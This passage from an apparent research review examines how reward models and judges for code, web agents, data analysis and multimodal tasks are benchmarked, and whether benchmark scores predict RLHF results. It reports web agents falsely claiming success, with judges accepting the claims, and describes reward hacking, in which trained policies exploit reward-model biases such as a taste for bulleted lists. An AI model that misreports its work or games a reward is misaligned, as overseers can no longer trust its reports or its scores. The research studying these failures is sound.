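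The last two rows of the table show the effect of training data. A reward model trained only on correctness pairs judged correctness well but scored below 60% on speed. Adding training pairs for the other four qualities improved every column, including correctness. Some of this gain may come from similarities in how the training and test pairs were built, because the team used the same method to collect GitHub pairs for both. The training pairs came from different projects and earlier dates, but about 90% of the test pairs for readability and memory were collected this way.

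The team also tested transfer between programming languages, with 50,000 training pairs in each case. A reward model trained only on Python scored 86.0% on Python and 83.4% on JavaScript, but 69.8% on C++. Training on all eight languages raised the C++ score to 83.6% and lowered the Python score only slightly, to 85.2%. Claims about code in general therefore need results from several languages.

A reward model can be accurate on pairs of programs and still rank a larger set poorly. The team had reward models rank 40 solutions to each of a set of contest problems and measured how well they placed fully correct ones in the top ten. Athene-RM-70B, the best existing model on the pairs, scored 25% to 29% depending on the language, while the much smaller Skywork model scored 90% to 91%.

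### Web agents

A reward model judges a web agent by its trajectory, which records the pages the agent saw, the actions it took and the reasons it wrote for them. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models. The 351 tasks include shopping, posting on a forum and updating schedules in office software. Six experts recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it risked unwanted side effects and whether it got stuck repeating itself. When two experts labeled the same trajectory, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

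The main measure of a judge is precision, the share of its accepted trajectories that succeeded. Recall is the share of successful trajectories that it accepts. The best of twelve language-model judges, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Nearly a third of the trajectories it accepted were failures, and an agent trained on all the accepted trajectories would learn to repeat those failures. These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better.

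The fixed rules that web benchmarks normally use to decide success had the opposite problem, with 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall. When a user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, the rules rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because they required the name alone. Such rejections can reverse the ranking of two models. On WebArena, one of the five sources of tasks, the rules gave Qwen2.5-VL a higher success rate than GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), while the experts put GPT-4o ahead (42.3% to 33.3%).

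Precision also depends on how often agents succeed. If the success rate is s, and the judge accepts a share a of successes and a share b of failures, then

precision = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

A judge that accepts 80% of successful attempts and 15% of failed ones has a precision of 84% when half the attempts succeed, but only 57% when a fifth do. A judge's precision on easy tasks therefore doesn't carry over to hard ones, even if it accepts the same percentages of successes and failures on both.

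Many of the judges' errors came from accepting agents' false claims about what they had done. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated this claim. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then reported success, which the judge also accepted.

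Showing the judge more of the page didn't solve this problem. A judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 61.5% with a text description of the page's structure. Its precision was 62.1% with both and 60.7% with neither.

### Judges that run code

Data analysis agents write code, run it on data files and use the output to decide what to do next. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that are hard to judge from the text. A silent error produces a wrong result without an error message, as when an agent says it has drawn a buffer zone on a map but the saved image doesn't show it. A grounding error comes from a wrong guess about the data, such as the name of a column. The program stops with an error message, and the agent can then check the file and correct itself.

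PRMs built for mathematics tend to accept silent errors and penalize grounding errors heavily, even when the agent goes on to reach the right answer. Qiu and colleagues tested the consequences with best-of-N selection on DABStep, a set of 450 data analysis tasks. They also trained DataPRM, a generative PRM with 4 billion parameters that can run its own code to check a step. It gives a score of 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a step with an error the agent can still correct, and 0 to a step with a fatal error.

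| Answer chosen by | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6% | 26.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM-32B | 32.7% | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| DataPRM | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

The smaller Qwen PRM got worse as it had more candidates to choose from, so the answers it scored highest were often wrong. With 16 candidates, DataPRM solved 13 more tasks than voting did on a test of 450. On a second test of 78 tasks, it solved only two more.

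Running code accounts for a small part of DataPRM's result. With 16 candidates, a variant that only reasoned in text solved 38.9% of the tasks, more than any of the mathematics PRMs. Letting it run code on the files raised this to 39.8%, and adding the three-level score raised it to 40.9%. DataPRM's checks also take more tokens, about 21,500 per judgment compared with about 7,100 for GenPRM.

In *ADAPRA*, Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026) found that running code helped more in longer projects. Their agent entered machine-learning competitions, and a separate judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 inspected its work and reported problems while the agent was still working. In one competition the agent had to recognize spoken commands, but a wrong file path made every test clip load as silence. The agent labeled all 158,538 clips "unknown", and its own record showed no error. The judge opened the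 predictions file, saw identical probabilities for every clip and traced the problem to the path.

The table gives the agent's average position on the competition leaderboards as a percentile, counting the best of five attempts at each task.

| Supervision | 38 easier tasks | 54 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| DataPRM | 54.6 | 23.1 |
| Judge that reads files but can't run code | 63.0 | 31.8 |
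| Judge that reads files and runs code | 69.0 | 36.1 |

The gain from running code is statistically significant on the easier tasks but not on the harder ones, where the judge accounted for 75% of the total cost.

DataPRM had improved the choice of answers on DABStep, but when Naik and colleagues used it to give the agent feedback during the work, the agent did worse than with no supervision. DataPRM's earlier success came from choosing among finished attempts. It judges one step at a time, so it can miss problems that span many steps, such as stopping at the first model that works. It is also far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered most. Still, the result shows that a PRM trained for data analysis can fail in a related task.

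### Images, audio and video

*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on questions that combine text, sound and an image or video. It calls the judges "ORMs", which here means omni-modality reward models, not outcome reward models. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different benchmark, also named Omni-RewardBench. This one covers nine tasks and lets the preferred response depend on criteria written in ordinary language, so scores from the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

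The benchmark from Chan and colleagues has 1,375 pairs of responses. One item combines the sound of something sliding on a rail with an image of an open window. The right answer is that someone is pulling the window. The rejected response, based on the sound alone, is that someone is pulling a door.

Eight models wrote the responses and eight scored them, with two models doing both. The team combined the evaluators' rankings, dropped responses whose scores varied too much between evaluators, and had people review the rest. This makes the labels more reliable, but it may also remove the hardest cases, because evaluators tend to disagree on those.

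Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest pairwise accuracy, 83.8%. GPT-4o came close with 81.9% even though it received only another model's written description of the sound, so a high score doesn't show that a judge can interpret sound itself. The order changed when judges scored each response separately, as best-of-N and RLHF usually require. Gemini fell to 71.9%, below Ola-7B, a small open model with 75.8%.

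The team also compared benchmark scores with results from using the judges to choose among answers. The correlation was 0.94 on tasks drawn from the same distribution as the benchmark and 0.72 on other tasks. Based on the squared correlations, benchmark scores account for 88% of the variation in results on the similar tasks and 52% on the others. The precision of these estimates depends on the number of models tested. With ten models, a correlation of 0.72 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.93.

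*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can judge individual steps when a problem includes an image. Its 9,745 test cases, made from questions in science, mathematics and common sense, cover three uses of a process reward model (PRM): finding errors, choosing among finished solutions and choosing the next step during a search. GPT-4o inserted the errors. Three people checked a sample of 300 cases and agreed more than 95% of the time.

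All twelve models in the experiment were general models prompted to act as judges, and their rankings changed with the task. InternVL2.5-38B scored highest at finding the first error, with 55.3, but only 55.4 at choosing the next step, where random choice scores 50. GPT-4o scored 51.2 and 84.7 on the same two tasks. It also chose the right solution from five candidates 85.3% of the time, but one of the five was always the reference solution, which a judge might recognize by its style, as in RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

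Other judges assess model-generated images. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers this with four tasks, including making an image from a written description. Experts labeled 1,000 pairs of responses for each task, and the responses came from 23 models and agents.

### Labeling costs and tests of training methods

The less a task resembles a short question with an answer key, the more benchmark developers have to choose between a few expensive labels and many that may be wrong.

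| Source | What it adds | Where the labels come from | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM | Long arguments without a final answer | Lean and a language model | Two training sets under one recipe, and finished models |
| Themis | Several qualities and programming languages | Measurements, annotators and accepted code changes | Training sets, and finished models |
| AgentRewardBench | Actions on websites | Six experts | Finished models and ways of prompting them |
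| DataPRM | Actions on files, with errors the agent can correct | A language model, which matched people on 86 of 100 checks | Judge designs, and rewards for training a policy |
| Omni-RewardBench (Chan) | Sound, images and video | Eight evaluators, then human review | Finished models |
| MPBench | Images, and choosing the next step | Errors planted by GPT-4o, with a sample checked by people | Finished models |

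Lean labeled about 152,000 proof steps without human annotators, but many of its "incorrect" labels may be wrong. Experts labeled 1,302 trajectories for AgentRewardBench more reliably, but still disagreed on about one in ten. When evaluating agents, a judge that checks files also costs more per use.

Only one of these projects directly tests whether adding process rewards improves a trained policy. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a reward that gave equal weight to the final result and DataPRM's average step score. The model scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two data analysis tests, and beat the same model trained on final results alone. This supports using process rewards outside mathematics to supplement outcome rewards, but not to replace them.

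Unlike Lee's team, which did so across 14 subjects, none of the projects trains an ORM and a PRM on the same solutions and compares them. The projects' benchmarks can help a developer choose a judge for proofs, code or agents, but they do not show whether step labels or outcome labels are better for training one.

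## Checking whether benchmark scores predict results in use

Developers use benchmarks to predict which reward model will choose the best answers or train the best policy. Benchmark scores are fairly good predictors of how well a reward model chooses answers, but much less reliable predictors of training results. Among good reward models, the one with the higher score sometimes trains the worse policy.

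### Why good rankings can still train a bad policy

During RLHF, a policy can learn to exploit reward model errors that a benchmark's fixed responses rarely reveal. Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of a benchmark's pairs correctly but adds a little to the score for every bulleted list. If few of the benchmark's responses contain more than one list, this bias barely lowers the model's accuracy. During training, though, responses with more lists score higher, so the policy produces them more often. After enough steps, it may turn every answer into lists, a kind of response the benchmark never contained. The scores keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

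A reward model's accuracy on a fixed dataset can rise while its accuracy on the policy's own responses falls. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models that differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy, a small open model called Pythia-2.8B. The other pairs came from a standard preference dataset. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, labeled all the pairs in place of humans. The reward model trained on none of the policy's responses was the most accurate on the dataset's responses, at 76.2%, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked it. But it was the least accurate on the policy's responses, at 58.7%, and those are the ones a reward model scores when it is used to train the policy. The reward model trained only on the policy's responses scored 63.0% on the dataset's responses and 66.0% on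 the policy's.

### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N avoids much of this trouble because the generator doesn't change. Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 candidates for each prompt in seven tests, and 113 reward models chose among them. The correlation between a reward model's average on the benchmark and its average on the seven tests was 0.87. Among the benchmark's domains, factuality was the best single predictor. Mathematics predicted results in mathematics and coding well, while Focus and Ties were weaker predictors overall.

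Of the seven tests behind the 0.87, two cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), and the others cover programming, short factual questions, short reasoning problems, precise instructions and open-ended requests. Only AlpacaEval 2 covers the last of these, so the result provides little evidence about choosing among legal memos or short stories. Chan's team, working with sound and images, also found a weaker correlation on tasks unlike those in their benchmark.

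Malik's team also deliberately used a weak generator. They tried three stronger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but these produced so many correct candidates that the team could not tell reward models apart. With those generators, a reward model's results on one test no longer tracked its results on another. A benchmark score is therefore likely to predict less for a developer with a strong generator.

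More candidates can also make results worse, as they did with the smaller Qwen PRM on data analysis tasks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part has 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, and 32 responses to each prompt from the same language model, so the paper can plot how often a reward model's choice is right as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. On MBPP-Plus, a programming test, many reward models got worse beyond a certain point. Although a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer, it is also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model overrates. Results from best-of-4 may therefore not hold for best-of-32.

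### The same reward models in training

An early experiment compared the two uses directly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that differed in how many of their training labels the team had flipped. Each one then took a turn as the "true" reward while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 comparisons without any human labeling. For each comparison they calculated the share of the possible improvement that the substitute delivered:

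share = (true reward after training on the substitute − true reward at the start) / (true reward after training on the true reward − true reward at the start)

If training on the true reward raises that reward from 2 to 6, and training on the substitute raises it from 2 to 5, the substitute achieves 3/4 of the gain. Wen and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between this share and the substitute's accuracy on RewardBench's items. It was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

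The difference could be much larger within single subjects. Accuracy on the mathematics items had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics but only 0.15 with PPO results there. For code, the figures were 0.72 and 0.53. Even best-of-N results, which were easier to predict, had weak correlations across subjects. Accuracy in the other four categories, including chat and safety, had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with best-of-N results in mathematics.

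The ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in label noise. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with a more varied set of 17 reward models, using each to train a copy of Tulu 3 8B SFT. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy and the training prompts. The best-of-16 column averages a different set of tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

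| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

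In the first row, the benchmark scores span almost 19 points and the scores after training span 1.2. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, 49.8, produced a policy that scored 60.2. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 candidates, but they barely improved the policy. The one that ranked first on both measures raised the policy's score by 0.4 points.

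Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results is about 0.7, but this depends on three reward models that the team deliberately made worse by flipping labels. For the other 14, the correlation is about −0.7. The benchmark can therefore help identify a bad reward model for PPO, but it couldn't be used to pick the best one in this experiment. The correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results for the same 14 reward models is about 0.7.

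Other benchmarks would have misled a developer in the same way. On the original RewardBench, the three Llama-based models score 88.6 to 89.3, and the nine in the first row score 76.2 to 85.9.

### Whether the reward model must match the policy

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT were built from the same base model, so the mismatch lies only in their later training. The gap remained when the team loosened the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the finished reward model.

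These results don't show why lineage matters. Reward models slightly favored responses from their own base model in a separate test, which may be part of the reason. The finding is also based on just one policy and three reward models from the same starting point.

There is at least one clear exception. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models. NVIDIA built the reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and one of the policies from Qwen3-8B-Base, which belongs to a later series. RLHF raised that policy's score on ArenaHard, a chat test, from 70.0 to 90.1. The reward model was about nine times the size of the policy, which may have made up for the mismatch.

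The two teams agree on the second kind of mismatch, unfamiliar prompts. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, so they drew their RLHF prompts from that data. They also left out mathematics because including it lowered the score on a competition test by 2%.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, so researchers can check those reasons for a problem that accuracy scores don't reveal. Lai and colleagues compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on three benchmarks, including PPE's set of human votes. They then used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B under the same settings. Reward scores rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B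 kept improving on tests of reasoning, coding, instruction following and general chat.

To explain the difference, the team measured what they call spurious correctness:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with wrong reasons / all right verdicts

In one example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The better response is sympathetic and happens to use a bulleted list, while the worse one is clinical. A judge that prefers the first response because of its list gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. Gemini 3 Pro identified such cases by comparing the judge's reasons with a reference explanation, which it had also written for most of the items.

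| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

A policy trained with the first judge could earn reward by adding lists, which is consistent with the collapse. But the two judges also differ in size and training, so this comparison doesn't show that bad reasons caused the collapse. A second experiment is better evidence. The team trained two more copies of Qwen3-14B as judges. One earned a reward for every correct verdict, and the other earned it only when its reasons also matched the reference. On HelpSteer3, training on verdicts alone raised accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training on reasons as well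 raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered spurious correctness to 29.2%. The policies trained with these judges averaged 59.4 and 61.7, respectively, on eight tests, up from 53.9.

Lai and colleagues also propose a score that counts a verdict only if the reasons are right. For RRM-32B on RewardBench 2, this score is 0.885 × (1 − 0.367), or 56%. The score's correlation with the trained policies' results was between 0.92 and 0.96 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. Much of this difference comes from RRM-32B. For the six trained policies with published averages, which don't include RRM-32B's, accuracy correlates with the results at 0.65 to 0.81 and the stricter score at 0.81 to 0.92. The stricter score still correlates more strongly, but with six policies a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

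The team acknowledges that there can also be more than one good reason to prefer one response in a pair. A judge that reasons soundly but differently from Gemini would lose points unfairly.

### Scores that are too close together

Training can fail through reward hacking, but it can also fail because the policy hardly changes, even when the reward model ranks every response correctly. Training algorithms such as PPO make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average, and the size of the increase depends on how far above average it scores. If all the policy's responses to a prompt get nearly the same score, the policy barely changes.

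Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good, a middling or a poor response. Reward model A scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. Reward model B scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, wrongly ranking the poor response above the middling one. A ranks all three pairs correctly and B only two, but B's reward variance is 400 times as high (0.107 compared with 0.00027).

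Their first theorem gives a minimum for the training time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount. That minimum is proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

In the example, it is about seven times as long for A as for B, because the cube root of 400 is 7.4. A second theorem, for a simplified kind of policy, shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily many times slower than an almost completely inaccurate one. Neither result applies to best-of-N, where only the top-ranked response matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

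To test the theory, the team added a sixth reward model to the five described earlier. They made it by squeezing ArmoRM's scores, which served as the true reward, closer together without changing their order. The variances below are comparable because the team first put all the scores on a common scale.

| Training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, dataset's responses |
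|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| None, squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, an imperfect reward model even did better than ArmoRM's unsqueezed scores, though its gains leveled off sooner. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94.

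These correlations come from six reward models, one of which was built to illustrate the argument. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy isn't always a negative sign. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses fall together from one model to the next, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. It does show that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee fast training.

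High variance isn't enough either. In another experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy and the fastest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them. The best of the four also changed from one policy to another, so no single ranking of reward models could have been right for all those policies. The best model changed because a reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly identical scores to another's.

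The training algorithm also matters. GRPO, which was used for *Nemotron-Cascade*, divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. This should partly offset the disadvantage of closely spaced scores, although Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for GRPO too.

### Which ranking errors harm training

Ordinary accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes slow training down, some make no difference and some speed it up. In their simplest model, each response has a strength that determines its probability, and training changes the strength at the rate

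probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

Training makes a response less likely if it scores below average, so a small error in its score usually doesn't matter. A response that the policy almost never produces has little effect on training, whatever its score.

Less intuitively, some reward model errors can help training. Suppose the policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. Training reinforces each response in proportion to its probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.28 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent one. The policy therefore moves toward the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre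 response at −1 would prevent this.

Shang and colleagues found this effect in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two writing constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only when it satisfied both could teach it both.

This analysis led to harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a ranking error if every rejected response scores below the average of the policy's own responses to the prompt. Suppose that average is 1.0 and a reward model gives the chosen response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.6. The metric does not count this error, because training would discourage both responses. It would count the error if the rejected response scored 1.4.

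The team tested the measure with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, repeating each training run three times. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the possible gain. But its rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so none of these was significant on its own. The team calls robust evaluation an open problem. The measure also has to be recalculated for each policy, which rules out a single public leaderboard.

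### What counts as a better policy

Three of these studies treated a reward model's scores as the ground truth, which makes experiments easier to run but doesn't test what people prefer. Frick and colleagues instead trained language models with several reward models and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous responses. Among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results in the votes. Lai and colleagues object that the experiment trained the language models with direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of responses. A model trained this way has less opportunity to discover new ways of exploiting the reward model, so the votes may understate how badly some of the reward models would do under PPO.

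The choice of test can also change which reward model appears better. Wang and colleagues trained four reward models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the same preference data and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The reward models' RewardBench scores run from 92.0% to 95.2%, and the largest makes 40% fewer errors than the smallest. Without a correction for style, the policy trained with the smallest reward model did much better on ArenaHard. It had mainly learned from that reward model to write longer responses. With the correction, the policy trained with the largest did better. It also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition, while results on code differed by less than 1%.

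Training settings can hide or expose such weaknesses. With the smallest reward model, training stayed stable for 350 steps under the team's initial settings, and for 950 steps after the team limited extreme scores and changed how it averaged the loss. A reward model that fails in one lab's training run may therefore work in another's.

Even a successful RLHF run can damage abilities that don't raise the reward. The 8-billion-parameter policy gained 20 points on ArenaHard, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as word limits, fell from 70.8 to 50.1. Its coding scores rose by about 11 points, although the RLHF prompts contained no code. A later training stage, in which a program checked whether responses followed the instructions, made up the loss on IFEval. A developer who needed strict formatting and stopped after RLHF would have judged the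 same reward model a failure.

### When a score is enough

A benchmark score is a reasonable basis for choosing a reward model for best-of-N if the benchmark covers the same kind of task and the generator still makes many mistakes. A developer can check the choice with little effort by generating candidates for a few hundred real prompts, having the leading reward models choose among them, and grading the results. The number of candidates should match the number planned for use, since a reward model can do well with 4 candidates and badly with 32.

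A benchmark score is useful for ruling out reward models for RLHF. In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, every reward model that scored below 42 on RewardBench 2 produced a worse policy than the nine well-matched ones. Above 42, the score didn't help, so the final choice needs a training run with the developer's own policy, prompts and algorithm. Before starting one, a developer can measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses, check how widely its scores for those responses vary, and read its reasons if it writes any. The run should also test abilities that the reward model may not value.

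These conclusions rest mostly on results for chat, mathematics, code and instruction following. Malik's, Lai's and Wang's teams report no separate training results for law, medicine or creative writing, so a high benchmark score in one of those domains is not yet evidence that a reward model will train a better policy there.

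## Designing a comparison that can support a general claim

A developer can choose between two reward models with a trial run. A researcher who claims that one training method beats another in general is also making a claim about tasks that nobody has tested. To support it, the researcher can follow this procedure:

1. Name the population of tasks that the claim covers.
2. Sample domains from that population and keep some of them out of training.
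3. Train both methods from the same base model on the same data budget, several times each.
4. Test the reward models on answers from several generators.
5. Report the difference in each domain before any average.

### Naming the tasks

A general claim could cover every university subject, every request people send to a chatbot, or every case a particular law firm handles. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy have added uncertainty from which questions the benchmark happened to include.

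A general claim about reward models also depends on which domains the test includes. A good way to choose them is to sort a sample of recorded user requests into domains, then draw domains at random. To avoid missing an important kind of task, researchers can first divide the domains into groups and draw at random from each, which is called stratified sampling. Sensible groups would separate tasks with and without an answer key, and tasks with short and long responses, since reward models have behaved differently on these.

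*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. It found that 27.0% used convenience sampling, which means taking items that were already at hand.

### Why more questions can't replace more domains

Suppose method A's true advantage over method B, averaged over the population of domains, is μ percentage points, and that this advantage varies across domains with standard deviation t. Each question counts as +100 points if only A's reward model gets it right, −100 if only B's does, and 0 otherwise. Within a domain, these results have standard deviation s. If the two models get different results on a quarter of the questions, s is about 50 points.

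With n questions, the measured advantage in a domain varies around that domain's true advantage with variance s²/n. The true advantage varies around μ with variance t². The two sources are independent, so their variances add up to t² + s²/n. Averaging over D independently drawn domains divides the sum by D:

variance of the average advantage = t²/D + s²/(Dn)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The table uses t = 4 and s = 50.

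| Design | Total questions | t²/D | s²/(Dn) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 domain, 500 questions | 500 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 points |
| 1 domain, 7,000 questions | 7,000 | 16.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 points |
| 14 domains, 150 questions each | 2,100 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 points |
| 14 domains, 500 questions each | 7,000 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 points |

Extra questions in one domain reduce only the second term, so the standard error can't fall below 4 points. Suppose A leads by 5 points on 7,000 mathematics questions. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead is 3.8 to 6.2 points in mathematics, but −2.9 to 12.9 points across the whole population of domains. The researcher couldn't calculate the second interval from the mathematics results alone, because estimating t requires more than one domain.

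With several domains, a reader can estimate the standard error from a published table without knowing t or s. The standard deviation of the measured domain advantages already includes both kinds of variation, so the reader only has to divide it by √D. Zeng and colleagues found that training on many subjects improved VersaPRM by between 0.8 points (history) and 6.9 points (law) over its starting point. The average gain is 3.0 points and the standard deviation is 1.7, which gives a standard error of 0.45 and an interval of about 2.0 to 4.0. The gain would therefore probably hold on average in other exam subjects of the same kind.

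Other comparisons vary much more. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested language models on the same question-answering task in several languages. One model led another by 20.4 points in Hindi but trailed it by 6.4 in German, with standard errors of only 0.9 and 1.4. A researcher who tested only one of these languages and generalized to the other would have confidently picked the wrong model.

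The formula also implies that if setting up a new domain uses as much of the budget as c questions, the most efficient number of questions per domain is (s/t)√c. With c = 100, that is 125 questions. A comparison using fourteen domains with 150 questions each would detect a true average advantage of 3 points only about half the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 29 domains.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also found that adding tasks soon makes little difference. Ranking AI agents on 15 tasks from each benchmark gave an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and using 30 tasks raised it to 0.98. The paper notes that a high correlation doesn't make the full ranking valid.

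Questions within a domain can be related. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Grouping the questions by passage made the standard error three times as large as treating every question as independent did.

### When the domains aren't a random sample

The calculation assumes that the domains are independent random draws from the population, but in practice they aren't. Benchmark developers choose domains where they can find questions and check answers. The 14 categories of MMLU-Pro also all use multiple-choice questions, so if that format favors one method, it does so in all 14.

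A shared effect like this adds a correlation r between the domains' departures from μ. The first term of the variance then becomes

t²(1 + (D − 1)r)/D

With r = 0.3, the standard error for 14 domains of 150 questions rises from 1.5 to 2.6 points, and adding more domains of the same kind would never bring it below 2.2. r can't be estimated from the results, because an effect common to every domain doesn't add to the spread between them. VersaPRM's interval can't account for such an effect either, so it applies to multiple-choice exams and not to legal memos or treatment plans.

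A researcher can limit the claim to the domains tested. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) does this by treating the four broad domains of MMLU as fixed, which avoids using only four domains to estimate how much all possible domains vary. A claim about domains in general requires adding domains from different sources, including some without answer keys.

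### Training both methods fairly

An ordinary test set has new questions on subjects that were in the training data. Lee and colleagues used three extra exams with new questions in science, medicine and law, but the training data covered all of these subjects. Their results therefore show transfer to new exams but are not evidence of transfer to new domains.

A stricter test leaves out one domain at a time. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) did this with a model that judges whether web agents follow policies. In each of five rounds, the team trained it on four domains and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was about 93% in the training domains and averaged 90.8% in the excluded ones. Closely related domains, such as physics and engineering, should be left out together, or the test will be too easy.

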